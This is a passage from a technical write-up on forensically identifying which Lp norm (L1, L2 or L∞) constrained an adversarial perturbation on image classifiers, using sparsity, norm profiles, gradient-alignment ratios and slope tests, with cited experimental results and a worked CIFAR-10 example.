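An L1 attack that leaves most coordinates unchanged is always closer to the L2 attack than to the L∞ attack. The L2 attack, however, can be closer to either one. With a Gaussian gradient, the L1 attack must change about 22% of the coordinates, or about 660 on CIFAR-10, to be as close to the L2 attack as the L∞ attack is. With a Laplace gradient, it must change only 8%, or about 250.

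L1 attacks often change few coordinates. Shirian and colleagues found a median effective sparsity of 37 for L1-APGD on CIFAR-10, about 1% of the coordinates. At that sparsity, the cosine in the table is 0.29 to 0.40 between the L1 and L2 attacks, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 between L2 and L∞. By angle, these L2 attacks are therefore closer to L∞ than to L1, contrary to the common picture of L1 and L2 as the similar pair.

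An L1 attack would hardly look more like an L2 attack if it changed its chosen coordinates by unequal amounts. The perturbation closest to the gradient g that changes only a given set of coordinates is g with every other entry set to zero. Its cosine with g is the square root of the fraction of g's squared length that lies in those coordinates. For the 1% of coordinates where g is largest in magnitude, this maximum cosine is still only 0.29 with a Gaussian gradient and 0.40 with a Laplace one. For the top 20%, it is 0.81 and 0.88.

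L1 and L2 perturbations can agree much more closely if the gradient is strong in only part of the image. Suppose a quarter of the coordinates have Gaussian gradients and the rest have gradients close to zero, as might happen if the object fills a quarter of the picture and the background barely affects the classifier's output. An L1 attack on 5% of the coordinates then changes a fifth of the coordinates in that quarter. L1 and L2 are the more similar pair in this example, since their cosine rises to 0.78, while the cosine between L2 and L∞ drops to 0.40 because most of the L∞ perturbation's length is in the background.

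An attack labelled L1 can have exactly the same direction as an L2 attack. If a programmer divides the gradient by its L1 norm and multiplies by ε₁, the result satisfies the L1 budget, but it is the L2 step at a different length. It is a weak L1 attack, gaining 2.70 per unit of budget instead of 4 in the eight-coordinate example. An investigator who recovered the direction perfectly could distinguish it from an L2 attack only by the pattern of lengths across several images.

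The victim model's training also affects how alike the perturbations look. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) compared the directions of L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The researchers collected L2 perturbations for many images, found the main directions in which they varied, and measured how much of each perturbation type lay along these directions. With ordinary training, the perturbations were spread over many directions. After TRADES, a form of adversarial training, all three types lay mostly within the top 250. The researchers attribute this to a less curved decision boundary, which leaves attackers fewer directions in which to cross it.

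Two perturbations can lie in the same 250-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space and still point in very different directions, because two random vectors in a 250-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. Sharing the subspace is therefore limited evidence that the perturbations are alike. The finding also applies equally to L∞, so it does not show that L1 and L2 are especially similar to each other. It suggests that adversarial training brings all three types closer together, which would make the norm harder to identify in general.

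### Random points in norm balls

Attackers choose unusual points in their norm balls, so the difficulty of telling the norms apart is very different for points chosen at random from the same balls.

In a high-dimensional ball, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. A researcher can sample a random direction for an L1 or L2 ball by drawing n independent numbers from the density proportional to exp(−|x|ᵖ) and dividing them by their p-norm. This density is Laplace for p = 1 and Gaussian for p = 2. For the L∞ ball, each coordinate is uniform between −ε and ε. With thousands of coordinates, the entries of a single vector closely follow the distribution they were drawn from, apart from scale.

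Effective sparsity alone is then enough to identify the ball. Its expected value is approximately n/2 for L1, 2n/π (about 0.64n) for L2 and 3n/4 for L∞. On CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, these values are 1,536, 1,956 and 2,304, with standard deviations of about 28, 19 and 15. A threshold between the L1 and L2 values can be about nine standard deviations from each, so errors would almost never happen. The balls become easier to tell apart as n grows, because the gaps between the expected values grow in proportion to n, while the standard deviations grow only in proportion to √n.

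Because of the same concentration, the overlap between the balls depends sharply on the ratio of the budgets. A random point in the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball when its effective sparsity is at least (ε₁/ε₂)². On CIFAR-10, almost all of the L1 ball's volume is inside the L2 ball if ε₁/ε₂ is 38, and almost none is if the ratio is 41, with the switch near √1536, about 39.2. Schechtman, Zinn and Schmuckenschläger studied such intersections of norm balls in general. With the CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 0.5, the ratio is 24, so practically the whole L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball. The L2 ball is much larger, so only a tiny part of it lies inside the L1 ball.

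These results provide little information about attacks. A random point in the L1 ball has an effective sparsity of about 1,536, compared with a median of 37 for L1-APGD. An L∞ attack that moves every coordinate by the full budget has an effective sparsity of 3,072, compared with 2,304 for a random point in the L∞ ball. For L2 attacks, the value depends on the gradient. If the gradient's entries are Gaussian, the one-step perturbation has the same distribution of entries as a random point in the L2 ball. If they are Laplace, the perturbation's entries look like those of a random point in the L1 ball, and an investigator who used random points as templates would mistake this L2 attack for an L1 attack.

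### Where real attacks fall

*Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) measured how often perturbations from PGD under one norm also satisfied the budget for another. The attacks were on ordinarily trained classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The L1, L2 and L∞ budgets were 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST; 3, 0.2 and 4/255 for the traffic signs; and 2, 0.1 and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results as percentages.

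| Attack and ball | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attack, inside L2 ball | 4.5 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 attack, inside L1 ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1 attack, inside L∞ ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L∞ attack, inside L1 ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 attack, inside L∞ ball | 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 16 |
| L∞ attack, inside L2 ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1 and L2 perturbations hardly overlapped. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, only L2 and L∞ perturbations overlapped substantially. Croce and Hein contrast this with the volumes of the balls, since most of the L1 ball lies inside the L∞ ball. For MNIST, the chance that a random point in the L1 ball has any coordinate above 0.1 is about 10⁻³³, but every perturbation from the L1 attack had at least one such coordinate.

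The effective-sparsity threshold explains most of the separation between L1 and L2. The threshold is about 11 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 225 for the traffic signs and 400 for CIFAR-10. An L2 perturbation with a Gaussian or Laplace gradient has an effective sparsity of roughly 400 to 500 on MNIST and 1,500 to 2,000 on CIFAR-10, so at its full L2 length its L1 norm is far too large for the L1 ball. Many MNIST pixels have little room to move because they are at the end of their range. This lowers the effective sparsity on MNIST, but it would have to drop below 11 to change the result.

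The L1 attack, by contrast, was below the threshold. In their robustness tests, Croce and Hein set it to change 1% of the coordinates per step on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 10% on the other two datasets. That is about 8 pixels per step on MNIST and 307 coordinates on CIFAR-10. The attack can reach new pixels as the steps accumulate, which probably explains the few MNIST and Fashion-MNIST perturbations that fell inside the L2 ball.

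If the traffic-sign images were 32 × 32 pixels in colour, each step changed about 307 coordinates, more than the threshold of 225. A single full-budget step would therefore have been inside the L2 ball, but none of the finished perturbations were. On CIFAR-10, a single step that changed 307 coordinates equally would also have fitted in the L∞ ball, but no finished perturbation did. The full attack must have concentrated its changes. This could happen if the same coordinates had large gradients at many steps and soft thresholding removed the smaller changes elsewhere. The number of coordinates changed per step therefore does not reliably predict the final effective sparsity.

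Croce and Hein chose the budgets so that no ball would contain another, because they wanted to test a defence that guarantees robustness under every norm. For L1 and L2, this requires ε₂ < ε₁ < √n ε₂. On MNIST, any L1 budget between 0.3 and 8.4 would have met the condition. They also aimed for an L2 budget slightly below √(ε₁ε∞), which is roughly the L2 radius guaranteed for a linear classifier that is robust at the L1 and L∞ budgets. If ε₂ were exactly √(ε₁ε∞), changing ε₁/ε∞ coordinates by ε∞ each, or 10 pixels by 0.1 on MNIST, would use up all three budgets. The rule therefore places the threshold at a very sparse pattern, which suits an L1 attack but is far too concentrated for a typical L2 attack.

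The zeros in the table are correct for the chosen budgets, but a larger L1 budget could have changed some of them. On CIFAR-10, an L2 perturbation with a length of 0.1 and an effective sparsity of 1,536 has an L1 norm of 3.9, which exceeds a budget of 2 but not a budget of 4. By doubling the L1 budget, Croce and Hein could have brought many of the same L2 perturbations inside the L1 ball.

At the other extreme, an L1 budget can be so small that nearly every L1 perturbation also satisfies the L2 budget. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, tested CIFAR-10 models against L1 attacks with a budget of 0.5 and L2 attacks with a budget of 0.25, among others. The threshold is only 4, so an L1 perturbation that spread its budget evenly over four or more coordinates would lie inside the L2 ball. The L1 budget allows an attacker to move a single coordinate by half its range,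 or many coordinates by very little. With so small a budget, it is unsurprising that the L1 attacks lowered one model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 81%, and this result reflects the budget more than the norm.

Kang and colleagues showed that a poor choice of budgets can distort a related comparison, between the strengths of different attacks. When they deliberately left out the small L1 budgets and the large L2 and L∞ ones, the L1 attack appeared stronger than the L2 and L∞ attacks, which the full set of results did not support. They recommend testing each attack with budgets ranging from those that have almost no effect on a model trained to resist that attack to those that substantially reduce accuracy. Researchers reporting the overlap between norm balls could likewise use a range of budgets and show how the percentages change.

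### What the overlap reveals about gradients

The cosines depend on whether real gradients have heavy tails, and the L2 attacks that fell inside the L∞ ball give some evidence about this. A full-length L2 perturbation fits in the L∞ ball when its largest change is at most ε∞/ε₂ times its L2 norm. For CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, which have the same image size, this means that no coordinate may change by more than 4.35 times the root-mean-square change. If gradient entries were independent, about 96% of one-step perturbations would fit under a Gaussian distribution and about 0.1% under a Laplace distribution. Croce and Hein measured 16% for CIFAR-10 and 0.3% for the traffic signs.

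Both figures are much closer to the Laplace prediction than to the Gaussian one. The comparison is rough, because PGD adds up several gradients and neighbouring pixels are not independent. But correlation between neighbours would tend to raise both predicted percentages, so it can't explain why so few perturbations passed. The Laplace column of the cosine table probably fits these two classifiers better. Even in that column, an L1 attack on 1% of the coordinates is further from the L2 attack than the L∞ attack is.

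The measured 100% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is compatible with both Gaussian and Laplace gradients. The L∞ budget for these datasets allows changes of up to 9.3 times the root-mean-square change, and either kind of gradient would nearly always stay within that limit.

### Likeness to the eye

Garaev and colleagues state in the journal *Algorithms* that L2 and L∞ perturbations look similar. That comparison does not include L1. They consider both kinds invisible to people at the budgets they used, 0.25 for L2 and 0.03 for L∞, and add that L∞ perturbations are much harder for a model to resist.

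Their own measurements separate the two kinds completely. For every perturbation that fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, they divided the L2 norm by the L∞ norm. This ratio is 1 if only one coordinate changes and √3072, about 55.4, if all coordinates change equally. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios.

| Training of the model | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6–14.4 | 43.6–55.4 |
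| Adversarial, against L2 | 3.3–14.3 | 45.8–55.4 |
| Adversarial, against L∞ | 1.6–7.3 | 45.4–55.4 |

On a second dataset, CINIC, the highest L2 value was 15.2 and the lowest L∞ value was 39.7. Any threshold between those values would therefore have correctly classified every PGD perturbation in both sets of experiments. If the investigator has δ, a single measurement can easily distinguish two kinds of perturbation that look the same to a person.

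At the low end of the L2 range, a perturbation with a ratio of 1.6 has 39% of its squared length in a single coordinate. An investigator who looked only at its largest changes might well suspect an L1 constraint, although an L2 attack produced it. This was the most extreme case on the model trained against L∞ attacks, where only 10% of the L2 attacks succeeded. On the ordinarily trained model, the most extreme perturbation had about 5% of its squared length in one coordinate.

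L1 and L2 perturbations do not look especially alike to a person viewing the altered images. At full length, the L2 perturbations of the ordinarily trained model peaked at about 4 to 14 levels of an 8-bit image, compared with an L∞ budget of just under 8 levels. The L1-APGD perturbations that Shirian and colleagues measured had a median peak of 0.31, or 79 levels, and changes of that size can show up as isolated specks.

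L1 and L2 perturbations look more alike when a researcher displays the perturbation itself, magnified until the largest change reaches full brightness. In an L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 with a Laplace gradient, the largest change is typically about 8.6 times the average, so only about 42 of the 3,072 coordinates appear at more than half brightness. The viewer sees a few dozen bright specks on a nearly uniform background. An L1 perturbation with an effective sparsity of 37 would look much the same, apart from the faint background. With a Gaussian gradient, about 190 coordinates would be that bright, and in a one-step L∞ perturbation all of them would be. This may be why L1 and L2 perturbations look alike in magnified pictures even when the angle between them is large.

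Saving the altered image in 8-bit form can remove part of the faint background. If the clean image also has 8-bit values, rounding cancels every change smaller than half a level. For an L2 perturbation with a Laplace-distributed gradient and Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1, rounding would set about 78% of the changes to zero and reduce the effective sparsity from about 1,536 to about 630. With a budget of 0.5, it would cancel only about 26% of the changes. Exact zeros in a saved image may therefore result from a small L2 budget rather than an L1 constraint, even though an unrounded L2 step changes every coordinate with a non-zero gradient.

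### When no test can separate them

Visual likeness and overlapping balls both leave open whether an investigator can tell the norms apart. Suppose L1 and L2 attacks are equally common. For each possible perturbation, the best an investigator can do is to name the norm more likely to have produced it. The resulting error rate is

½ Σ min(P(δ | L1), P(δ | L2)),

where the sum runs over all possible perturbations. The two norms are statistically indistinguishable when the two distributions are the same, which makes the error rate one half. If no perturbation is possible under both, the error rate is zero.

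The error rate in inferring the norm can be low even when the L1 and L2 perturbations have a large cosine. With a Laplace gradient, a signed L1 attack on 20% of the coordinates has a cosine of 0.83 with the L2 attack. But the L1 perturbation is exactly zero in 80% of its coordinates and its other changes are equal in size, while the sizes in the L2 perturbation vary continuously. These patterns identify the attack, so an investigator with the unrounded δ would never confuse the two, even if each perturbation satisfied the other's budget.

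L1 and L2 perturbations can be identical if the gradient has the right form. Suppose that for an MNIST image the gradient has the same size at 25 pixels and is zero everywhere else, and that all 25 have room to change within the valid pixel range. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 changes each of these pixels by 0.4. For an L1 attacker with a budget of 10, every way of dividing the budget among the 25 pixels is equally good. If the attacker divides it evenly, the two perturbations are identical, and no measurement of δ, x or g can reveal which norm the attacker used.

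Real gradients are unlikely to have such exact ties, but a partial resemblance is much easier to produce. An L2 attack on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian gradient confined to 58 coordinates has an effective sparsity of about 37, the same as the L1-APGD median. An investigator could not distinguish the two by effective sparsity alone, but one who also knew the gradient could check whether the changes were proportional to it, as they are in a one-step L2 attack, or whether many coordinates with a clear gradient had not moved.

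## Identifying the norm when the perturbation is known

An investigator who has the perturbation δ can measure it on its own or compare it with others from the same attacker. With the clean input and the victim model, the investigator can also test δ against the loss gradient g. The gradient tests follow from the formulas for one-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses several of the same quantities to choose a norm for adversarial training rather than to infer an attacker's norm.

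### The norm profile of one perturbation

The norm profile consists of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of δ, its effective sparsity and a histogram of the sizes |δᵢ|. An L∞ attack should leave many coordinates at one common maximum. In a CIFAR-10 perturbation with Gaussian or Laplace entries, usually only one coordinate is within 1% of the maximum, so a few hundred coordinates in that range would be strong evidence of an L∞ bound. An L2 attack typically gives a smooth spread of sizes, and a concentrated L1 attack gives many zeros and a few large changes.

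Sample CIFAR-10 measurements in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, by Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, show that the norms alone can reveal a lot about the attacker's constraint. One FGSM perturbation had an L1 norm of 91.9, an L2 norm of 1.66 and an L∞ norm of 0.03. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 0.03 would give norms of 92.2, 1.66 and 0.03, so nearly every coordinate must have been at the maximum. Two PGD perturbations had effective sparsities of about 2,680 and 2,530, and their average changes were about 76% and 67% of the largest change. This fits an L∞ attack in which some gradient signs flipped between iterations.

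The L0 count is much less useful. A perturbation from JSMA, an attack that selects the most influential input features, had an effective sparsity of about 49, yet all 3,072 coordinates counted as changed. Tiny numerical differences probably account for the other changes. An investigator using this count should ignore changes below some tolerance, such as half an intensity level in an 8-bit image.

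Profiles separate L∞ from the other norms more reliably than they separate L1 from L2. *EAD* (2017) compared the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), an iterative fast gradient method (I-FGM) under three norms, and the elastic-net attack (EAD), which penalises both L1 and L2. EAD's final perturbation was the successful one with either the smallest elastic-net penalty or the smallest L1 norm. The effective sparsities in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average norms.

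| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, L2 | 130 | 1,210 | 108,000 |
| I-FGM, L1 | 160 | 1,220 | 107,000 |
| I-FGM, L2 | 158 | 1,230 | 108,000 |
| I-FGM, L∞ | 423 | 2,400 | 173,000 |
| EAD, smallest elastic-net penalty | 76 | 266 | 1,980 |
| EAD, smallest L1 norm | 41 | 98 | 655 |

The L1 and L2 versions of I-FGM have almost the same effective sparsity on all three datasets, as expected if the L1 version follows the gradient and uses the L1 norm only to scale it. EAD perturbations are far more concentrated. An investigator who saw an effective sparsity of 100 on CIFAR-10 could reasonably suspect an L1 penalty, but a value of 1,220 would not rule out an attack labelled L1.

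The profile can also wrongly indicate an L∞ constraint when the perturbation is very large. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2023) gives the norms of one C&W perturbation and one elastic-net perturbation on CIFAR-10. Both have an L2 norm of 33.87, with L1 norms of 1,793.76 and 1,795.76 and L∞ norms of 0.867 and 0.864, respectively. The average coordinate moved by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effective sparsity is about 2,800 for both, which is in the range of an L∞ attack, although neither method limits L∞. With changes this large, many pixels must have reached black or white, so the pixel range probably affected the result more than the norm did.

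When the attacker saves the image in 8-bit form, rounding can make a very small L2 perturbation look as if it had an L∞ bound. Suppose an L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 has Gaussian entries and a length of 0.076, so that the root-mean-square change is 0.35 levels. Rounding turns about 85% of the changes into zeros and nearly all the others into changes of exactly one level, so the histogram has some 470 coordinates at a common maximum. A spike at one or two levels is therefore weak evidence of an L∞ bound, while a spike at eight levels is hard to explain by rounding.

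### Metrics beyond the norms

Norms ignore where the changes are in the image, so other distance metrics might separate attacks better. Puccetti and colleagues tested this in the study that supplied the FGSM, PGD and JSMA measurements, a 2024 paper from an Italian cybersecurity conference. They wanted to know whether evaluators could group similar attacks and test a defence against only one from each group.

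They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, which gave 22,200 altered images for each of two classifiers, ConvNet12 and ResNet50. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative form BIM, PGD, C&W, elastic net, DeepFool, NewtonFool, JSMA, a universal-perturbation attack, and three that do not need the model's gradient (ZOO, Boundary and HopSkipJump). C&W required too much computation to run on ResNet50. For each image, they computed the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms and eight image-quality metrics: mean squared error, PSNR-B, UQI, ERGAS, RASE, SAM, SCC and VIF. The quality metrics measure such things as blocking artefacts, errors in each colour channel and the loss of visual information.

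They then clustered the images by their metrics and used the metrics to predict whether each attack would succeed and whether two detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, would detect it. Clustering put FGSM, BIM and PGD together, and on ConvNet12 it also grouped Boundary, HopSkipJump and elastic net. Boundary and HopSkipJump were the most consistent pair. On ConvNet12, a model trained on the metrics of one predicted the detectors' output on the other with a Matthews correlation of 0.64 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On ResNet50 the correlations fell to 0.23 and 0.41. Most other groupings changed with the classifier or the type of analysis, and they concluded that reducing the set of attacks would put the evaluation at risk.

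Puccetti and colleagues had reported more promising results in 2023. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, predicted the detectors' output from the same kinds of metrics with about 94% accuracy. But when they left one attack out of training and tested on it, accuracy in predicting MagNet's output ranged from 100% for BIM to 40% for C&W.

Both studies examined algorithms and detectability, so their results bear only indirectly on the norm. The 2024 study pooled very different strengths of the same attack. Its PGD budgets ranged from 0.01 to 10, although an L∞ budget above 1 restricts nothing when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1. Clusters of raw metrics may therefore reflect the size of a perturbation as much as its shape. The norm could also partly explain the clusters, since FGSM, BIM and PGD commonly use L∞, while Boundary and elastic net both penalise L2, but the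 researchers did not test this. Until someone repeats the experiment with norm labels and matched strengths, there is little reason to expect image-quality metrics to identify the norm when the norm profile is inconclusive.

### Comparing perturbations from one attacker

In the constant-norm test, the investigator looks for the norm that a budget-bounded attacker holds close to ε on every image. The investigator computes each norm for every perturbation, then divides that norm's standard deviation across the images by its mean. Suppose an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 takes one step on each CIFAR-10 image, and the gradients have effective sparsities from 1,200 to 1,900. The L2 norm is 0.5 every time, but the L1 norm ranges from 17.3 to 21.8. The calculation works for any p, so the investigator can also try values such as 1.5 or 4 and see which gives the smallest ratio.

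Minimum-norm attacks produce perturbations whose norm varies from image to image. To first order, this norm is the required change in loss divided by ‖g‖_q, a bound that *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) also derives, and both the required change and ‖g‖_q depend on the image. Wide variation under all norms therefore suggests a minimum-norm attack, but does not show which norm the attack minimizes.

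Budget-bounded attacks also produce perturbations whose norms vary across images when evaluators search for the smallest successful ε on each image. Dong and colleagues did this with a binary search, and *EAD* used a grid search for its FGSM and I-FGM results. If the grid were coarse, an investigator could notice that the norm the attack bounds takes only a few distinct values. With a fine grid or a binary search, the investigator would probably see only continuous variation.

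The step size can also make the test fail. The I-FGM attacks in *EAD* used ten steps of ε/10. Under L2, these steps reach the full budget only if all ten gradients point in the same direction. If every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.5, the total length is 74% of ε, and the length will vary with the curvature of the loss around each image. Under L∞, a single coordinate whose gradient keeps its sign is enough to reach ε, so the norm stays constant. The other coordinates end at multiples of ε/5, provided that no gradient is zero and no pixel reaches the end of its range. This spacing is further evidence of an L∞ attack.

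### Alignment with the gradient

With the clean input and the model, the investigator can ask how efficiently δ uses each norm. Hölder's inequality states that g · δ ≤ ‖g‖_q‖δ‖ₚ, so the ratio

hₚ = (g · δ) / (‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ)

is at most 1. It is the share of the largest possible first-order loss gain that δ achieves for its Lp norm. For L1 the gradient's norm in the denominator is L∞, for L2 it is L2, and for L∞ it is L1. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) uses the same inequality to prove which perturbation is best under each norm.

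A high ratio is meaningful only in comparison with the ratios for the other norms. In the eight-coordinate example, the L2 step has ratios of 0.68, 1 and 0.68 under L1, L2 and L∞, while the L∞ step has 0.35, 0.72 and 1. Mehouachi and Jabari point out that the cosine between the one-step L2 and L∞ perturbations depends on the gradient and equals √(s/n), where s is the gradient's effective sparsity. If that cosine is close to 1, no comparison of directions will separate the two norms, and the investigator can check this before running any test.

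A ratio close to 1 does restrict δ for intermediate norms. *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities* (2026) proves that, for every p strictly between 1 and ∞, a vector that nearly reaches the maximum must lie close to the one given by the power rule. For p = 2, a simple calculation shows that a ratio of 0.95 means δ differs from the scaled gradient by at most 32% of its length.

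L1 and L∞ give no such guarantee. Under L∞, coordinates with almost no gradient can change in any way without affecting the ratio much. Under L1, several very different perturbations can have high ratios if many coordinates have gradients near the maximum. An L1 step spread over many coordinates also has a ratio below 1. With a Gaussian gradient on CIFAR-10, a SLIDE step on the top 1% of coordinates has an L1 ratio of about 0.8, but its L2 and L∞ ratios are 0.29 and 0.04, so L1 is still clearly the best fit.

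The investigator also has to use a loss that matches the attack. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The obvious candidate for the target is the label the model gives to x′. For a minimum-norm attack, the difference between the model's scores for the correct label and the wrong one may fit better than either loss.

### The slope test

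The Hölder ratio compares a list of candidate norms, but a regression can estimate p directly. Under the power rule, |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), a formula that *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) derives for a general Lp version of FGSM. Taking logarithms gives

log|δᵢ| = constant + (1/(p − 1)) log|gᵢ|.

A slope b corresponds to p = 1 + 1/b, so the expected slope is 2 for p = 1.5, 1 for L2, 0.5 for p = 3 and 0 for L∞. L1 has no finite slope and shows up instead as coordinates that did not move. The investigator must leave these zeros out of the regression but should check where they are, because zeros at coordinates with large gradients and room to move are evidence against both L2 and L∞.

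Very large values of p are hard to distinguish from L∞. Mehouachi and Jabari trained models with norms up to and beyond p = 32. At p = 32, the slope is 1/31, so a coordinate with a tenth of another's gradient changes 93% as much. In an 8-bit image where the larger change is eight levels, the smaller one is seven, and a little noise in the gradient would hide the difference.

Errors in g always bias the slope toward zero. Suppose an L2 attack uses a Gaussian gradient and the investigator's values of log|gᵢ| have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, perhaps because the attacker used a substitute model. The expected slope falls from 1 to 0.55, suggesting p ≈ 2.8. A slope between 0 and 1 is therefore more likely to come from an L2 attack with a poorly known gradient than from a deliberate choice of an unusual norm.

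### How real attacks depart from the tests

Iteration matters most. The one-step directions are optimal only up to an error proportional to ε², according to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018). Halving the budget ε therefore cuts that error to about a quarter, until 8-bit rounding becomes the larger problem. For bigger budgets, it helps to take the gradient at x + δ instead of x. Mehouachi and Jabari show that the best perturbation in an Lp ball then still follows the power rule, assuming the loss is convex near the input, which they found reasonable after a few epochs of training.

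An investigator should therefore run the gradient tests at both x and x′. A one-step attack should fit better at x, and a long PGD run that has converged should fit better at x′. If the gradients at the two points are nearly parallel, the choice of point hardly matters. If the gradients differ greatly and neither fits well, the attack may have stopped before converging.

Dong and colleagues' momentum iterative method adds past gradients to the current one to steady the direction of the steps. Under L2, this makes δ more likely to align poorly with the gradient at either end of the attack, because δ then reflects earlier gradients. Under L∞, a steadier direction should cause fewer sign changes and leave more coordinates at the limit, making the histogram easier to read.

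FGSM with a random start leaves only about half the coordinates at the maximum. In the version that Mehouachi and Jabari give, the attacker adds noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε to each coordinate, takes a step of size ε, and clips the result. A coordinate ends at exactly ±ε if its noise has the same sign as the step, and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and ±ε. This lowers the effective sparsity on CIFAR-10 from 3,072 to about 2,590. An investigator who required every coordinate to be at the maximum would wrongly reject L∞, so a large spike there in the histogram is a better test.

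Clipping to the pixel range is easier to correct because the investigator can see which pixels of x′ are black or white. The slope test should exclude those pixels. For the Hölder test, the investigator can replace the denominator with the largest gain possible within both the norm ball and the pixel range. Under L∞, for example, each coordinate moves by ε or by the room left in the pixel range, whichever is smaller.

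Rounding can't be corrected in that way. It raises some small changes to a full level, which flattens the slope among the remaining coordinates. A change of three levels may be off by 17% and a change of one level by 50%, so the regression should rely on the larger changes.

### A worked case

Suppose an investigator has two 8-bit CIFAR-10 perturbations, A and B, made from the same clean image. The gradient has a magnitude of 0.97 at 50 coordinates, 1.03 at another 50, and 0.02 at the remaining 2,972. Perturbation A changes 2,918 coordinates by eight levels each. The other 154, all with weak gradients, were already at the limit of the pixel range. Perturbation B changes only the 100 coordinates with strong gradients, by 13 levels each. Every change has the same sign as the gradient at that coordinate.

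| Measurement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 91.5 | 5.10 |
| L2 norm | 1.69 | 0.51 |
| L∞ norm | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| Effective sparsity | 2,918 | 100 |
| Hölder ratio, L1 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Hölder ratio, L2 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Hölder ratio, L∞ | 0.98 | 0.63 |

All the evidence on A points to L∞. The histogram has one spike, at eight levels, and the ratio for L∞ is 0.98, or exactly 1 after the correction for pixels without room to move the full eight levels. The slope is 0 although the strong gradients are about 50 times the weak ones. Even an attack with p = 32 would have moved the coordinates with weak gradients by seven levels instead of eight.

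For B the investigator can reject L∞. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 13 levels would also have moved the weak coordinates, and would have gained up to 59% more loss to first order. That leaves L1 and L2, and the slightly higher ratio for L2 does not justify choosing it.

An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.51 would move the strong coordinates by about 12.5 or 13.3 levels and the weak ones by 0.26, which round to 13 and 0. An L1 attacker who takes one SLIDE step of 5.1 on the top 100 coordinates also moves each by 13 levels. The saved perturbations are identical, so any measurement gives the same result for both. The slope test cannot distinguish them because the strong gradients differ by only 6% and rounding removes the corresponding difference in δ.

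The unrounded perturbation would be enough to identify the norm, and more images from the same attacker might be too. If the L2 norms of their perturbations were all about 0.51 while the L1 norms varied, L2 would be the better answer.

### Priors and the "undetermined" verdict

When the likelihoods are equal, as for B, the posterior probabilities equal the priors. Priors can come from the software that attackers are likely to use. Of the 12 attacks that Dong and colleagues tabulate, eight come in both L2 and L∞ versions, four use only L2 and none uses L1. An investigator might reasonably give L2 a higher prior than L1 on this basis, but should not set the prior for L1 to zero, because no evidence could then change it. A benchmark's contents are also a poor guide to what an attacker who wants to avoid recognition will use.

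The L1 hypothesis also needs to be divided by implementation, because different implementations produce different perturbations. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), a study of attacks on pathology images, enforced its L1 and L2 limits by rescaling the whole perturbation, which leaves the direction unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) pushed the coordinates with the largest gradients to their extreme values until the L1 budget ran out. Suppose the prior is 75% for L2 and 25% for L1, and half of the L1 attackers just rescale the gradient. If δ is exactly proportional to g, the probability of L1 is 14%, whereas an investigator who considered only sparse L1 attacks would put it at zero.

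Whether the investigator should name a norm depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If it is five times as bad, the investigator should name a norm only when its probability exceeds 80%. With the same 75% prior for L2, the verdict on B would be "undetermined between L1 and L2". This is more informative than "undetermined" alone because it rules out L∞, which a defender can act on.

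Low Hölder ratios under every norm suggest that the investigator has the wrong loss or model, or that the attacker used none of the listed norms. The L2 ratio is a cosine, so even 0.2 on CIFAR-10 is far above chance, but the investigator cannot tell from it which norm produced δ. The investigator should therefore report that none of the candidates fits, and check other losses and models before trying more norms.

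Some attacks combine norms, so there is no single norm to identify. The elastic-net attack minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss, β times the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm. With β = 0, this is the C&W objective. On MNIST, the effective sparsity calculated from the average norms in *EAD* falls from 134 at β = 0 to 116 at 0.0001, 76 at 0.001 and 32 at 0.01, with no sharp boundary between an L2 attack and an L1 attack. *EAD* also minimises the same objective with C&W's optimiser, which replaces each pixel value with a function of an unrestricted variable. The effective sparsity is then 130 at β = 0 and still 121 at β = 0.01. The L1 penalty hardly affected these perturbations, so an investigator with only the norm profile would have taken the attack for an L2 attack.

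## Identifying the norm from the altered input by sparse decomposition

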